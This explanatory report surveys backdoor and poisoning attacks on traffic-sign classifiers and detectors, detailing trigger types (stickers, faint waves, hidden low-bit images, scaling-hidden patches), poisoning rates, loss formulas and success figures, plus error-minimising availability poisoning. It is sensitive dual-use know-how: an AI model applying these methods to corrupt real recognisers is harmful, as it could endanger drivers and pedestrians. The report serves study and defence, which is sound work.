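# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on traffic-sign recognition and two-stage detection systems

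## What does it mean to poison or backdoor a traffic-sign recogniser?

Traffic-sign recognition is the task of finding road signs in camera images and identifying them, so that a car can show the driver the speed limit or act on it. High- and mid-range cars already came with such systems by 2012, when *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues) compared people with computer programs on German signs. In that comparison, convolutional neural networks (image-processing networks that learn from examples) identified the signs more accurately than the human test subjects did.

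The attacks in this report exploit the fact that these networks learn from labelled images. Data poisoning means altering a model's training images or labels so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger can be a pattern, an object or a light effect. The target class is the label the attacker wants the model to give.

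The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a recogniser that did about as well as a normally trained one on ordinary test images, but labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on it. The sticker is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target class. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because the signs in the test images have no stickers.

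Poisoning and backdoors overlap, but an attack can involve one without the other. Availability poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and uses no trigger. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied one form of it, the *error-minimising* attack, to sign recognisers. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning any data, by editing the numerical weights of a finished model. Dirty-label poisoning changes the labels of the altered images, so that a stop sign with a sticker enters the training set as "speed limit", while clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct.

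### How evasion attacks differ

An odd sticker on a stop sign may be a backdoor trigger or part of an evasion attack, and a photograph of the sign does not show which. An evasion attack changes only the input to a model that was trained without tampering. The altered input is often called an *adversarial example*.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, by Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026, describes a recent evasion attack. The attacker prints a pattern on transparent film and shines an infrared torch through it onto a traffic sign. The pattern is visible to many car cameras but not to people. To find a pattern that works, the attacker repeatedly queries the classifier and observes how its output probabilities change. The attack does not alter the training data or the model.

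A backdoor attacker can choose almost any trigger and then teach the model to respond to it, whereas an evasion attacker has to search for a pattern that exploits the model's existing errors. Gu and colleagues point out that this freedom could make a trigger less noticeable than a sticker computed for an evasion attack. However, a backdoor attacker needs access both before the model goes into use and later at the roadside, and the earlier tampering leaves traces in the data or the weights that a defender can look for.

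*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) sorts attacks by whether the attacker manipulates the data, the model or the input. Evasion attacks manipulate only the input. These categories are useful but can overlap, since some hybrid attacks reviewed in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) need both a poisoned model and a specially computed input.

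### Four system designs

The published experiments attack four different designs, and a result on one does not automatically hold for the others.

The simplest design is a classifier that takes a small image, already cropped so that one sign roughly fills it, and outputs one name from a fixed list. It never receives a whole camera frame, so it does not have to find the sign.

One-stage and two-stage detectors both take the whole frame as input. A one-stage detector, such as those in the YOLO family, predicts boxes and classes in a single pass, while a two-stage detector first proposes regions and then classifies each one. Faster R-CNN, the best-known two-stage detector and the network that Gu and colleagues attacked, has three parts: a shared network that extracts features from the full image, a second that marks regions that might contain an object, and a third that classifies each region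 as a type of sign or "not a sign". *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) describes one-stage detectors as generally faster but less accurate, and notes RetinaNet as an exception because it outperformed Faster R-CNN.

In a cascade, two separately trained models divide the job. The detector processes the whole frame to find signs, and the classifier processes only the signs that software cuts out of it. In the usual arrangement, described in *Towards Effective Traffic Sign Detection via Two-Stage Fusion Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the detector also assigns each sign to a broad family, such as speed limits, and the classifier then determines whether the limit is 30, 40 or 70. If the detector picks the wrong family, such as height limits, the classifier cannot correct the mistake. Li and colleagues' own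 system avoids this by letting the detector predict the exact sign and then combining its scores with the classifier's. Other cascades use a detector with only one class, "sign", and leave all the naming to the classifier, which according to Zimmer and colleagues suits systems with many classes.

The term "two-stage" has two meanings. Li and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues use it for what this report calls a cascade, while the literature on object detection generally uses it for networks like Faster R-CNN. Below, "two-stage system" covers both designs, and the narrower names appear where the difference matters. It matters for poisoning because a cascade has two models to train, so an attacker could corrupt the classifier's data and leave the detector uncorrupted. The designs can also be combined. Ertler and colleagues use Faster R-CNN to find signs and a separate classifier to name them,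 which makes a cascade whose first stage is a two-stage detector.

### What the attacker controls

How easy these attacks are depends heavily on what the attacker controls. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) distinguishes full control of training from partial control. For traffic signs, it helps to treat the supplier of a pre-trained model as a separate case.

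The weakest attacker controls some of the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a realistic way to do this, which is to leave altered images on the internet for someone to collect. Builders of sign datasets do collect images this way. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than a million sign images from published datasets, dataset-sharing platforms and other public internet sources. They manually reviewed all 454 sign categories for consistency, which is not the same as inspecting each image for a planted pattern. The dataset is therefore exposed to this kind of attack, although no such attack on it has been reported.

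Such an attacker may not control the labels. The Mapillary dataset, for example, uses street photographs that members of the public upload, but 15 trained annotators labelled the signs in its fully annotated part, and at least two people looked at each one. Someone who uploads doctored photographs to such a project is limited to clean-label poisoning. Dirty-label poisoning works best against a trainer who does not check the images, because mislabelled ones are easy to spot, as Guo and colleagues note.

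A far stronger attacker controls the whole training run. An attacker can get this control through outsourcing, when a company without enough computing power sends its network design and data to a contractor and gets a trained model back. The contractor can change images, labels and learning settings at will, but the customer will test the model on held-out images that the contractor has never seen, and will reject it if accuracy falls below an agreed level. The customer can't defend itself by inspecting the training data, because it never sees the data as the contractor altered it.

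The third attacker publishes a pre-trained model for others to download. Developers often start from such a model and retrain part of it on their own images, because this takes hours, while training from scratch can take weeks. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular public collection of trained networks, and concluded that people often obtained models in ways that would let an attacker substitute a backdoored one. This attacker can reach many victims but does not control the last round of training, so the backdoor has to survive any changes the downloader makes. Abbasi and colleagues add that tampering with a published model's weights does not have to leave a trace in any training set.

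A high success rate achieved with full control therefore says little about what a stranger with a few doctored photographs could do.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence on classifiers comes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp and colleagues took its images from about ten hours of daytime driving video, keeping 30 images of each physical sign as the car approached it. The 39,210 training images therefore show only about 1,300 physical signs. The other datasets vary considerably in size and in what each image contains.

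| Dataset | Size | Classes | What one image shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (Germany) | 51,840 images, 12,630 of them for testing | 43 | A crop with one sign |
| LISA (United States) | 6,610 images with 7,855 signs | 47 | A whole frame, with boxes around the signs |
| Swedish Traffic Signs (STS) | 3,777 images with 5,582 signs | 20 | A whole frame, with boxes |
| TSRD (China) | 5,998 images | 58 | Mostly a close view of one sign |
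| Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), worldwide | 100,000 images, 52,453 of them fully annotated | 313 | A whole street-level frame, with boxes |
| TrojAI signs (synthetic) | Varies by round | Varies by round | An invented sign on a street background |

The figures for LISA, the Swedish set and MTSD come from Ertler and colleagues. The TSRD count comes from Zhao and colleagues, who list a Chinese set of 58 classes as CTSRD, which is probably the same collection. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, has a different purpose from the rest. It gives out trained models, some with backdoors and some without, and asks contestants to tell them apart.

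Experimenters often simplify a dataset before they attack it, so the class counts in the table can mislead. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 US images sorted into three groups (stop, speed limit and warning) and Swedish signs sorted into five. If a model misreads a stop sign and chooses a wrong class at random, it will choose "speed limit" half the time with three groups, but only about once in 42 errors with GTSRB's 43 classes.

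The difference between crops and frames matters more. Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page specifies one traffic sign per image, with a border of about 10% around the sign and image sizes from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels. Because every image contains a sign, a classifier tested on them cannot miss a sign or report one on an empty stretch of road. A separate benchmark from the same institute, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, tests the search for signs on 900 other images, each with zero to six signs.

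Finding signs is hard mainly because they are small. Li and colleagues report that in TT100K, a Chinese dataset with frames of 2048×2048 pixels, more than 40% of the signs cover less than 32×32 pixels, which is under 1/4,000 of the frame. A sticker one-fifth as wide as such a sign would span about six pixels, or about two after a system like Li and colleagues' shrinks the frame to 608×608 for speed. A detector might miss the trigger or the whole sign. In a cascade, a sign that the detector misses never reaches the classifier, so a backdoor in the classifier has nothing to act on. A success rate on crops therefore measures only the naming step and can't show whether the full system would find the sign, with or without the trigger.

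### The measures

Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without the trigger. A classifier that correctly classifies 12,378 of GTSRB's 12,630 test images has a clean accuracy of 98%. The gap in clean accuracy between a backdoored model and one trained without the backdoor matters because a large drop would reveal the attack.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If 950 stop signs carry a trigger sticker and the model labels 855 of them "speed limit", the ASR is 90%. Papers differ on which images they count. Guo and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class, while the formula that Abbasi and colleagues give covers the whole test set. For a model that ignores the trigger and makes no mistakes on a test set with three classes of equal size, the first definition gives an ASR of 0% and the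 second gives 33%. For detectors, Abbasi and colleagues extend the term to the share of triggered inputs on which the intended misbehaviour occurs, such as a missed object. Some papers on detectors also report a true detection rate, the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their correct class.

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker altered, and it depends on which images are counted in the total. If an attacker alters 200 images, all from one class of 1,000, in a training set of 40,000, the rate is 0.5% of the whole set and 20% of the class. There is a smaller ambiguity when the attacker adds images instead of replacing them. Adding 1,000 poisoned images to 9,000 clean ones gives 10% under Guo and colleagues' formula, which divides by the enlarged set, and 11% under Abbasi and colleagues' formula, which divides by the original set.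 Recent experiments use low rates. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), for example, includes tests on GTSRB at 0.5%, which would be about 196 images if the rate refers to the full training set.

Evaluating a detector also requires a measure of position. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 10×10 pixels, one of them shifted sideways by five, overlap on 50 pixels and together cover 150, so their IoU is 0.33. IoU is also low when the boxes differ greatly in size, even if one contains most of the other. In an example from Li and colleagues, a large box contains 91% of a small one, but their IoU is only 0.14. Evaluators commonly count a detection as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5.

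Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard accuracy score for detectors. For each class, the evaluator ranks the detections by confidence and measures how precision (the share of reported signs that are real) changes as recall (the share of real signs found) rises. The area under that curve is the class's average precision, and mAP is the mean over all classes. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 for three kinds of sign give an mAP of 0.80. Papers on detector backdoors use mAP on clean images much as papers on classifiers use clean accuracy, to show that the model still appears normal. However, mAP is not very sensitive to failure in a single class. If a detector with 43 classes failed completely on one of them, even stop signs, its mAP would fall by at most 2.3 percentage points.

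## How does poisoned training data plant a backdoor in a sign classifier?

An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the network by altering some of the training images. The victim's own training run then builds the backdoor. Most attacks follow the pattern of *BadNets*. The attacker picks some training images, usually at random, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to the target class and mixes them back in with the clean images. The victim then trains on the mixture as usual. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to training images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay the same. The attacker puts the trigger on signs of other classes only once the model is in use.

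### Why the network learns the trigger

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. Suppose the training set has N images. Let f(x) be the network's output for an image x, T(x) the same image with the trigger added, y the image's correct label and t the target class. In a dirty-label attack, the victim's software minimises

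L = (1/N) × [ Σ_clean ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ_poisoned ℓ(f(T(x)), t) ]

The first sum runs over the clean images and the second over the poisoned ones. The formula also covers clean-label attacks, where y already equals t for every image in the second sum. The penalty ℓ for one image is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. The penalty is 0.02 when that probability is 98% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

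A few poisoned images are enough because a network that has learned the clean signs well but ignores the trigger still has a high loss on them. If 1% of the images are poisoned and each has a loss of 4.6, they add 0.046 to the average loss, while the other 99% together add 0.02. The poisoned images then account for about 70% of the loss, so training keeps adjusting the weights until the network fits them too.

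Learning the trigger is easier for the network than memorising each poisoned image separately, because all the poisoned images have the trigger and none of the clean ones do. *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) explains that when two images show the same kind of sign but have different labels, the network can tell them apart only by the trigger. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a software benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, describes one defence that treats the trigger as a "shortcut" from other classes to the target, and another that uses the fact that networks fit poisoned images faster than clean ones.

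Clean-label attacks lack this advantage. If a training image shows a 50 km/h sign with a faint pattern over it and has the correct label, the network can predict the label from the sign alone, so it is less likely to learn to use the pattern. The attacker therefore has to poison a much larger share of the class. But the attacker wants the pattern to be enough to produce the label without being required for it, so the share can also be too large, as Barni and colleagues point out. If almost every 50 km/h sign in the training set had the pattern, the network would come to depend on it and would fail on ordinary 50 km/h signs.

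### One per cent of GTSRB

The copy of GTSRB that experimenters use has 39,209 training images, according to both *BackdoorBench* and *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025). That is one fewer than the totals given earlier imply. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an attacker alters 392 images and leaves 38,817 clean. A dirty-label attacker can take the 392 from any of the 43 classes, and can just as easily take 1,960 for a rate of 5%, which *BATT* (2022) and many other experiments use.

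The size of the target class limits a clean-label attacker. In *The Image Scaling Attack*, Reif, Stolz and colleagues target the 100 km/h sign, which makes up 3.30% of the training data (this share would be about 1,294 images in a set of 39,209). To poison 1% of the training data, the attacker would have to alter 30% of that class. Poisoning 5% is impossible, even if the attacker alters every image in the class.

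Because of this cap, papers tend to state dirty-label and clean-label poisoning rates as shares of different totals. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) poisons 10% of the whole training set in its dirty-label attacks and, it appears, 80% of the target class in its clean-label attacks. With a target class of 1,294 images, the 80% attack would alter about 1,035 images and the 10% attack 3,921.

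The total can differ as well. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) lists 26,640 training images for GTSRB, of which 1% is 266.

### Thirty frames of each sign

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) describes GTSRB as a dataset in which each real sign occurs only once. The car did pass each sign only once, but each pass supplied about 30 images, many of them nearly identical. The 1,294 images in the example above would therefore show only about 43 physical signs.

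This repetition probably helps a dirty-label attacker. If the attacker poisons 392 frames chosen at random from about 1,307 signs, roughly 340 signs will have at least one poisoned frame, and nearly all of those will also have more than 25 clean, correctly labeled frames. The training set then contains something close to a controlled comparison, in which the same sign in nearly the same light has one label with the trigger and another without it. Poisoning every frame of 13 signs would give almost the same poisoning rate, but the trigger would appear on far fewer backgrounds, and there would be no clean frames of those signs for comparison.

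The repetition can also help a defender. Someone who groups the frames by physical sign will notice if 29 frames of a sign are labeled "stop" and the thirtieth is labeled "100 km/h". A clean-label attack leaves no such inconsistency.

If an experimenter sets aside a random fifth of the training images for testing, almost every image in that fifth has near-copies among the images used for training, so a network can score well by remembering individual signs. The official test set avoids this problem because Stallkamp and colleagues kept all the frames of a sign on the same side of the split. The split in *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* probably kept them together too. Its 26,640 training images are exactly 888 groups of 30, and together with the 12,569 images that the paper lists for testing, they make up the 39,209 official training images.

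Reif and colleagues kept only two frames of each sign, one of medium size and the largest. They then added dozens of rotated, sheared, cropped and recoloured versions and held out a random 20% of the resulting images for validation, so the validation images closely resemble images in the training data. This does not affect their published success rates, which they measured on the 12,630 official test images.

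### Patches, overlays and warps

The simplest trigger is a patch, which replaces a small block of pixels and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. For its BadNets runs, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* uses a 3×3-pixel patch, which covers less than 1% of a 32×32 image. The physical equivalent of a patch is a sticker. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the GTSRB trigger is a yellow square that imitates a sticker, and the attacker poisons only 30 images per source class.

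Other triggers change the whole image slightly. An overlay, often called a *blended* trigger, mixes a faint second picture or noise pattern into the photograph. *WaNet* warps the image by an amount that people don't notice. *BATT* rotates the image by 16 degrees or shifts it by six pixels.

The less visible triggers often require the attacker to have more access. Of the 16 attacks that Wu and colleagues classify, nine need access only to the training data, while seven, including WaNet, need control of the training run. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), before any defence was applied, a patch reached an ASR of 93.4% on GTSRB with VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network. WaNet reached 98.3%, but someone who only supplies images could not carry it out in its original form. The WaNet model also had a lower clean accuracy than the patch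 model, 94.8% against 97.3%.

The attacker also has to deliver the trigger once the model is in use. *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification* (Reif, 2024) sorts attacks by whether unedited camera images can trigger them. Patches can work without editing if a physical object can stand in for them. Overlays, warps and the sinusoidal signal described next cannot, because the attacker would have to edit the picture between the camera and the classifier. Researchers have built light-based and paint-like triggers partly to avoid the need for editing, and a later section covers how those perform on real signs.

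### A faint wave as a clean-label trigger

Barni and colleagues designed their trigger for an attacker who can't change labels. To every pixel of a poisoned image they add

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

where i is the pixel's row, j its column, m the number of columns, f the number of waves across the image and Δ the strength of the signal. The result is a pattern of light and dark vertical stripes. They set f to 6, which on a 32-pixel image gives one wave every 5.3 pixels. In training they set Δ to 20, so no colour value moves by more than 20 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They describe the pattern as almost, but not perfectly, invisible. A smooth ramp from dark to light had worked on handwritten digits, but it was too hard for the network to detect in the busier photographs of signs.

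The sign experiments used the 16 largest GTSRB classes, with about 1,000 training images each, and LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network that reached about 98% accuracy without an attack. The attacker added the wave to 20% of the target class, about 200 images or 1.25% of the whole training set. The attacker could use a stronger wave at test time than in training, because the person who might inspect the training set never sees the test images.

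With "speed limit 50" as the target and a test strength of 30, the network labeled many signs from several other classes as 50 km/h. Other speed-limit signs were generally the easiest to convert, presumably because they differ from the target only in their digits. The network still correctly classified more than 95% of the unaltered signs in every class.

The attack success rate varied widely with the target and the strength of the test signal. As Barni and colleagues raised the strength, the rate rose from 73% to 83% for one speed-limit target, from 39% to 87% for another, from 52% to 93% for a prohibition sign, and from 26% to 78% for a danger sign. They also planted two backdoors in the same network, using waves of different frequencies. These succeeded 90% and 67% of the time at a test strength of 60.

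All of these rates are averages over the seven classes that were easiest to attack, out of 15. If the attack had failed completely on the other eight, a reported 83% would average out to 39% across all 15. The true average lies between the two. Barni and colleagues call the attack on signs effective "to some extent". Poisoning more of the class did not help much. A stronger signal in training would have helped more, but it would also have been easier to see.

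### Pictures hidden in the low bits

Steganography means hiding one message inside another. A computer stores each colour value in an image as an eight-bit number from 0 to 255, and the last three bits contribute at most 7 to that number. Those bits can be overwritten with a coarse version of a second image while barely changing the first.

Ahmadi, Chen and Lin (2024), in *Securing AI Models Against Backdoor Attacks*, used this space to hide a picture of a stop sign in GTSRB images. They changed the labels of the poisoned images to "stop", so the attack makes a car stop where it shouldn't, the reverse of the standard *BadNets* example. They poisoned less than 2% of the data and varied the size of the hidden picture, the size of the host image and the depth of the network.

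| Network | Clean accuracy without the attack | Clean accuracy with the attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with four convolutional layers | 97.0% | 93.8–96.5% | 60.9–92.6% |
| VGG-16 | 97.1% | 96.4–98.1% | 90.1–95.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.2% | 95.2–96.5% | 88.3–98.0% |

On the small network, the attack's success depended heavily on image resolution. In images of 100×100 pixels, hidden pictures 50 to 75 pixels wide gave an attack success rate of about 62%, and a full-size one gave 81%. In images of 224×224 pixels, the rate was above 90% for every size of hidden picture. The two deeper networks learned the trigger reliably in nearly every setting.

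Ahmadi and colleagues tested an attack but no defence, although they present their method as a way to make models more secure. ResNet-50 had a high attack success rate but lost between 1.7 and 3.0 points of clean accuracy. VGG-16 lost almost no clean accuracy and improved slightly in most settings, which suggests that part of these differences is variation between training runs.

Five years earlier, *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* used a similar method to hide text in images, but it needed a much higher poisoning rate. On GTSRB, the lowest rate that gave a high ASR (95.1%) was 22%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 4% was enough for 96.6%. The paper also found that longer hidden text needed less poisoning. That may be why Ahmadi and colleagues succeeded with under 2%, since a hidden picture can fill much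 more of the available space than a few words. However, they also used larger images and, in two cases, deep networks, which could also explain the lower rate.

Hidden bits have the same weakness on real roads as the sinusoidal wave, because nobody can paint a sign so that a camera records chosen values in the last three bits of every pixel.

### Poison that appears only after resizing

Image-scaling attacks hide the trigger from people but keep it at full strength in the network's input. A classifier takes images of one fixed size, so software first shrinks larger ones. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps pixels at regular intervals and discards the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels survive can plant the trigger by changing only those. The full-size picture then looks normal to anyone who inspects the dataset, but the shrunken version that the network receives contains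 the trigger.

Reif and colleagues write the task as an optimisation problem. Given a source image S and the picture T that the network should receive, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ (here a change to the whole image, not the wave strength above) such that

‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

In words, no pixel of the shrunken image may differ from T by more than a small tolerance ε. The problem is easy to solve for nearest-neighbour scaling, because each pixel of the small image is a copy of one pixel in the large one. Reif and colleagues shrank images from 800×800 to 64×64 pixels, which keeps 4,096 of 640,000 pixels, so an attacker can replace the entire small image by changing only one pixel in 156.

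Three versions of the attack were tested on a classifier with eight convolutional layers. The first was a dirty-label attack with a yellow patch that varied in shape, shade, size and position. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the model labelled 99.03% of triggered test images as "100 km/h", and its accuracy on clean images was 97.08%, compared with 97.14% without poisoning. The few failures were mostly on the priority-road sign, which is itself yellow. The 99.03% success rate covers the whole test set, including genuine 100 km/h signs, so the unpoisoned model also scores 3.31% on this measure. The patch also lowered the unpoisoned model's accuracy to 89.65% by covering part of the sign.

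In this version, scaling hides the patch, but the wrong label can still reveal the attack. The clean-label version avoids this by leaving the labels correct. Reif and colleagues used it to hide a green rectangle, always the same size and shade and in the same place, only in images of the 100 km/h sign.

| Share of the target class poisoned | Share of the whole training set | Clean accuracy | ASR |
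|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17% | 96.5% | 22.9% |
| 10% | 0.33% | 96.5% | 79.3% |
| 30% | 0.99% | 95.7% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 1.65% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 2.31% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

These rates are much higher than those of Barni and colleagues, who also left the labels correct and poisoned a similar share of the images. Their rates were probably lower because they had to keep their wave faint in the image the network learned from, while the green rectangle was invisible in the full-size image but reached the network at full strength. The two experiments also used different networks and image sizes.

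Reif and colleagues did not test the dirty-label attack with less than 5% of the set poisoned, so their results can't show how much more poison a clean-label attack needs. The clean accuracies in the table vary by more than a percentage point with no clear trend, and differences of that size between single runs probably mean little.

The third version has no trigger, so by the definitions used here it is poisoning but not a backdoor. Every training image of a priority-road sign becomes a give-way sign when scaled down, and vice versa, while the labels stay the same. The model confused the two classes in more than 98% of cases. The attack is easy to notice because clean accuracy fell to 84.94%.

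All three versions depend on conditions that GTSRB doesn't meet on its own. Its largest images are about 250 pixels wide, and Reif and colleagues enlarged everything to 800 pixels before attacking it. Shrinking a 250-pixel image to 64 keeps about one pixel in 15, so the changes would be much denser and easier to see, and an image smaller than 64 pixels doesn't shrink at all. The attacker also has to know the network's input size and the scaling method. According to Reif, methods that take account of every pixel resist the attack, and she counts the widely used Pillow library among the robust options. However, the experiments used Pillow with its nearest-neighbour setting, so a developer's safety depends on the setting as well as the library.

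Neither local trigger needs image editing once the model is in use. In a test on real signs, Reif and colleagues replaced both triggers with physical stickers.

### What the success rate depends on

Two years after *BadNets*, Rehman, Ekelhart and Mayer systematically evaluated backdoor poisoning on several traffic-sign datasets in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (2019). Nuding and Mayer then studied traffic-sign classifiers in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their images. Their paper, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), confirmed that this kind of training is also highly susceptible to backdoors.

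Later comparisons have tended to cover more attacks but fewer kinds of sign. *BackdoorBench*, for example, uses four datasets, of which only GTSRB contains traffic signs. *SoK* (2023), a study of trigger size, position, colour and poisoning rate on general images, noted that researchers had not yet determined which parameters most affect an attack's performance. This also makes the GTSRB results hard to rank, since nearly every experiment changes several things at once.

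| Trigger | Share poisoned | ASR on GTSRB | Inputs that the ASR covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow patch hidden by scaling (Reif and colleagues) | 5% of the set | 99.0% | All test images |
| Green rectangle hidden by scaling, labels correct (Reif and colleagues) | 30% of one class, about 1% of the set | 93.5% | All test images |
| Sinusoidal wave, labels correct (Barni and colleagues) | 20% of one class, about 1.25% of the set | 26–93% | The seven most easily attacked classes out of 15 |
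| Stop sign in the low bits (Ahmadi and colleagues) | Under 2% of the set | 61–98% | A test set of triggered images |

The poisoning rate matters most when the attacker has few images to poison. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) shows this with an unusually demanding attack, in which the attacker wants to be able to choose any GTSRB class as the target each time the backdoor is used. When half the training data was poisoned, a patch-based version succeeded in 99.3% of cases and a warping version in 99.9%. At a 10% poisoning rate, their success rates fell to 37.6% and 1.2%. That rate gives the attacker about 3,900 poisoned images, or only about 90 for each of the 43 targets if divided evenly. The paper's own method, which computes a separate trigger for each image and target, still succeeded in 99.7% of cases at this rate.

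The attacker's choice of images also matters at low poisoning rates. *BackdoorBench* reports that success often fluctuates widely when an attack is repeated with a new random selection. Its tests on GTSRB and CIFAR-10 compared random selection with three rules based on a clean model's uncertainty about each image. At a rate of 1%, random selection and the rule that picks images where the model's top two predictions are close generally did better than the other two rules. At 10%, the choice made little difference. A single run at 1% or below is therefore weak evidence, and averaging over several runs helps. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* averaged its results over 14 models per attack, trained with different target classes and random seeds.

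At a fixed low poisoning rate, whether an attack works can depend on the trigger. The clearest comparison uses everyday photographs in 100 classes, not signs. With 0.5% of the images poisoned and no defence, *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) reports an ASR of 94% for a blended overlay, 54% for WaNet and 16% for the sinusoidal wave. If that rate refers to the whole set, 0.5% is about half of one class, so the sinusoidal wave, a faint signal added to correctly labelled images, did poorly even with a large share of the target class poisoned. By contrast, Reif and colleagues got 99.8% on signs by poisoning half of one class with a solid green rectangle.

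Networks also differ in how readily they learn a given trigger, and clean accuracy does not predict this. When Ahmadi and colleagues hid a 75-pixel stop sign in 100-pixel images, the ASR was 62% for the small network, 93% for VGG-16 and 95% for ResNet-50, although the three networks' accuracies were within 1.3 points of each other without the attack. The four networks in *BackdoorBench*, which include a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches), all score between 97.6% and 98.8% on clean GTSRB images, so a developer could not use accuracy alone to judge how easily each would learn a backdoor from the same poisoned images.

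## Can poisoning harm a sign recogniser without any trigger?

Barni and colleagues warned that a clean-label attacker who adds a pattern to too many of a class's training images will produce a network that depends on the pattern and fails on ordinary signs. This failure is a flaw in a backdoor attack but the goal of availability poisoning, in which the attacker adds faint noise to the training images and leaves the labels correct. Signs on the road lack this noise, so the trained network misreads them without the attacker having to put stickers on them.

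Researchers have used *error-minimising* noise to poison traffic-sign data without a trigger. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced this noise as a way to protect privacy. People could add it to their photographs before posting them, so that a company collecting the photographs could not train a face recogniser on them. The same method becomes an attack when someone applies it to training data that a carmaker needs.

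### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

A network learns from an image only as long as its loss on that image is high. Error-minimising noise brings the loss down before the network has learned what the sign looks like. With θ for the network's weights, x_i for a training image, y_i for its correct label and δ_i for the noise, the attacker solves

min_θ (1/N) Σ_i min_{‖δ_i‖∞ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i)

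The limit ε keeps the noise faint. Huang and colleagues set it to 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, less than half the strength of the wave that Barni and colleagues added to training images.

Adversarial training, the standard way to harden a network against evasion attacks, has almost the same formula, but the inner minimum becomes a maximum:

min_θ (1/N) Σ_i max_{‖δ_i‖∞ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i)

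In the min-max version, the noise makes each image as hard as possible to classify, so the network has to find features that remain useful despite the noise. In the min-min version, the noise and the weights both lower the same loss, so the noise can lower it without the network learning to recognise the sign.

To find the noise, Huang and colleagues briefly train a source network, then adjust the noise to lower the network's loss. They repeat both steps until the network makes very few errors on the noisy images. Each round of training has to be short, presumably because a network that had learned the real objects would already have a low loss, which the noise could reduce only slightly.

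The victim then trains a different network on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, fell from 94.8% to 19.9% when each image had its own noise, and to 16.4% when all images in a class shared one pattern. Guessing would give 10%. The noise also worked on three network designs that were not used to make it.

The shared patterns resemble a set of clean-label triggers, one for each class, but the training set has no clean images from which the network could learn anything else. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) took networks trained on such data and tested them on the noise alone and on pictures carrying the noise of a different class. It concluded that the networks had learned the noise and not the pictures.

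Noise that raises the loss can also spoil a training set, although the evidence is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that this noise did not stop a model from learning when they computed it separately for each image. *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models* (2023) nevertheless lists it as one of the two main approaches to spoiling training data, citing other work from 2021 that generated the noise through adversarial training.

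### From 99.90% to 10.6% on traffic signs

The 2025 paper *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* applied error-minimising noise to two traffic-sign datasets, and the recognisers' accuracy fell from 99.90% to 10.6%. Such a large drop suggests that all or nearly all of the training images contained the noise, since in Huang and colleagues' tests, leaving a small share of the images clean was enough to prevent a collapse.

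The paper's remedy is to train on images altered with nonlinear transformations, which disrupt the noise. This brought accuracy back to 96.05%, a large but incomplete recovery. If the figures refer to the same network and dataset, the repaired model still makes about 40 times as many errors as the original.

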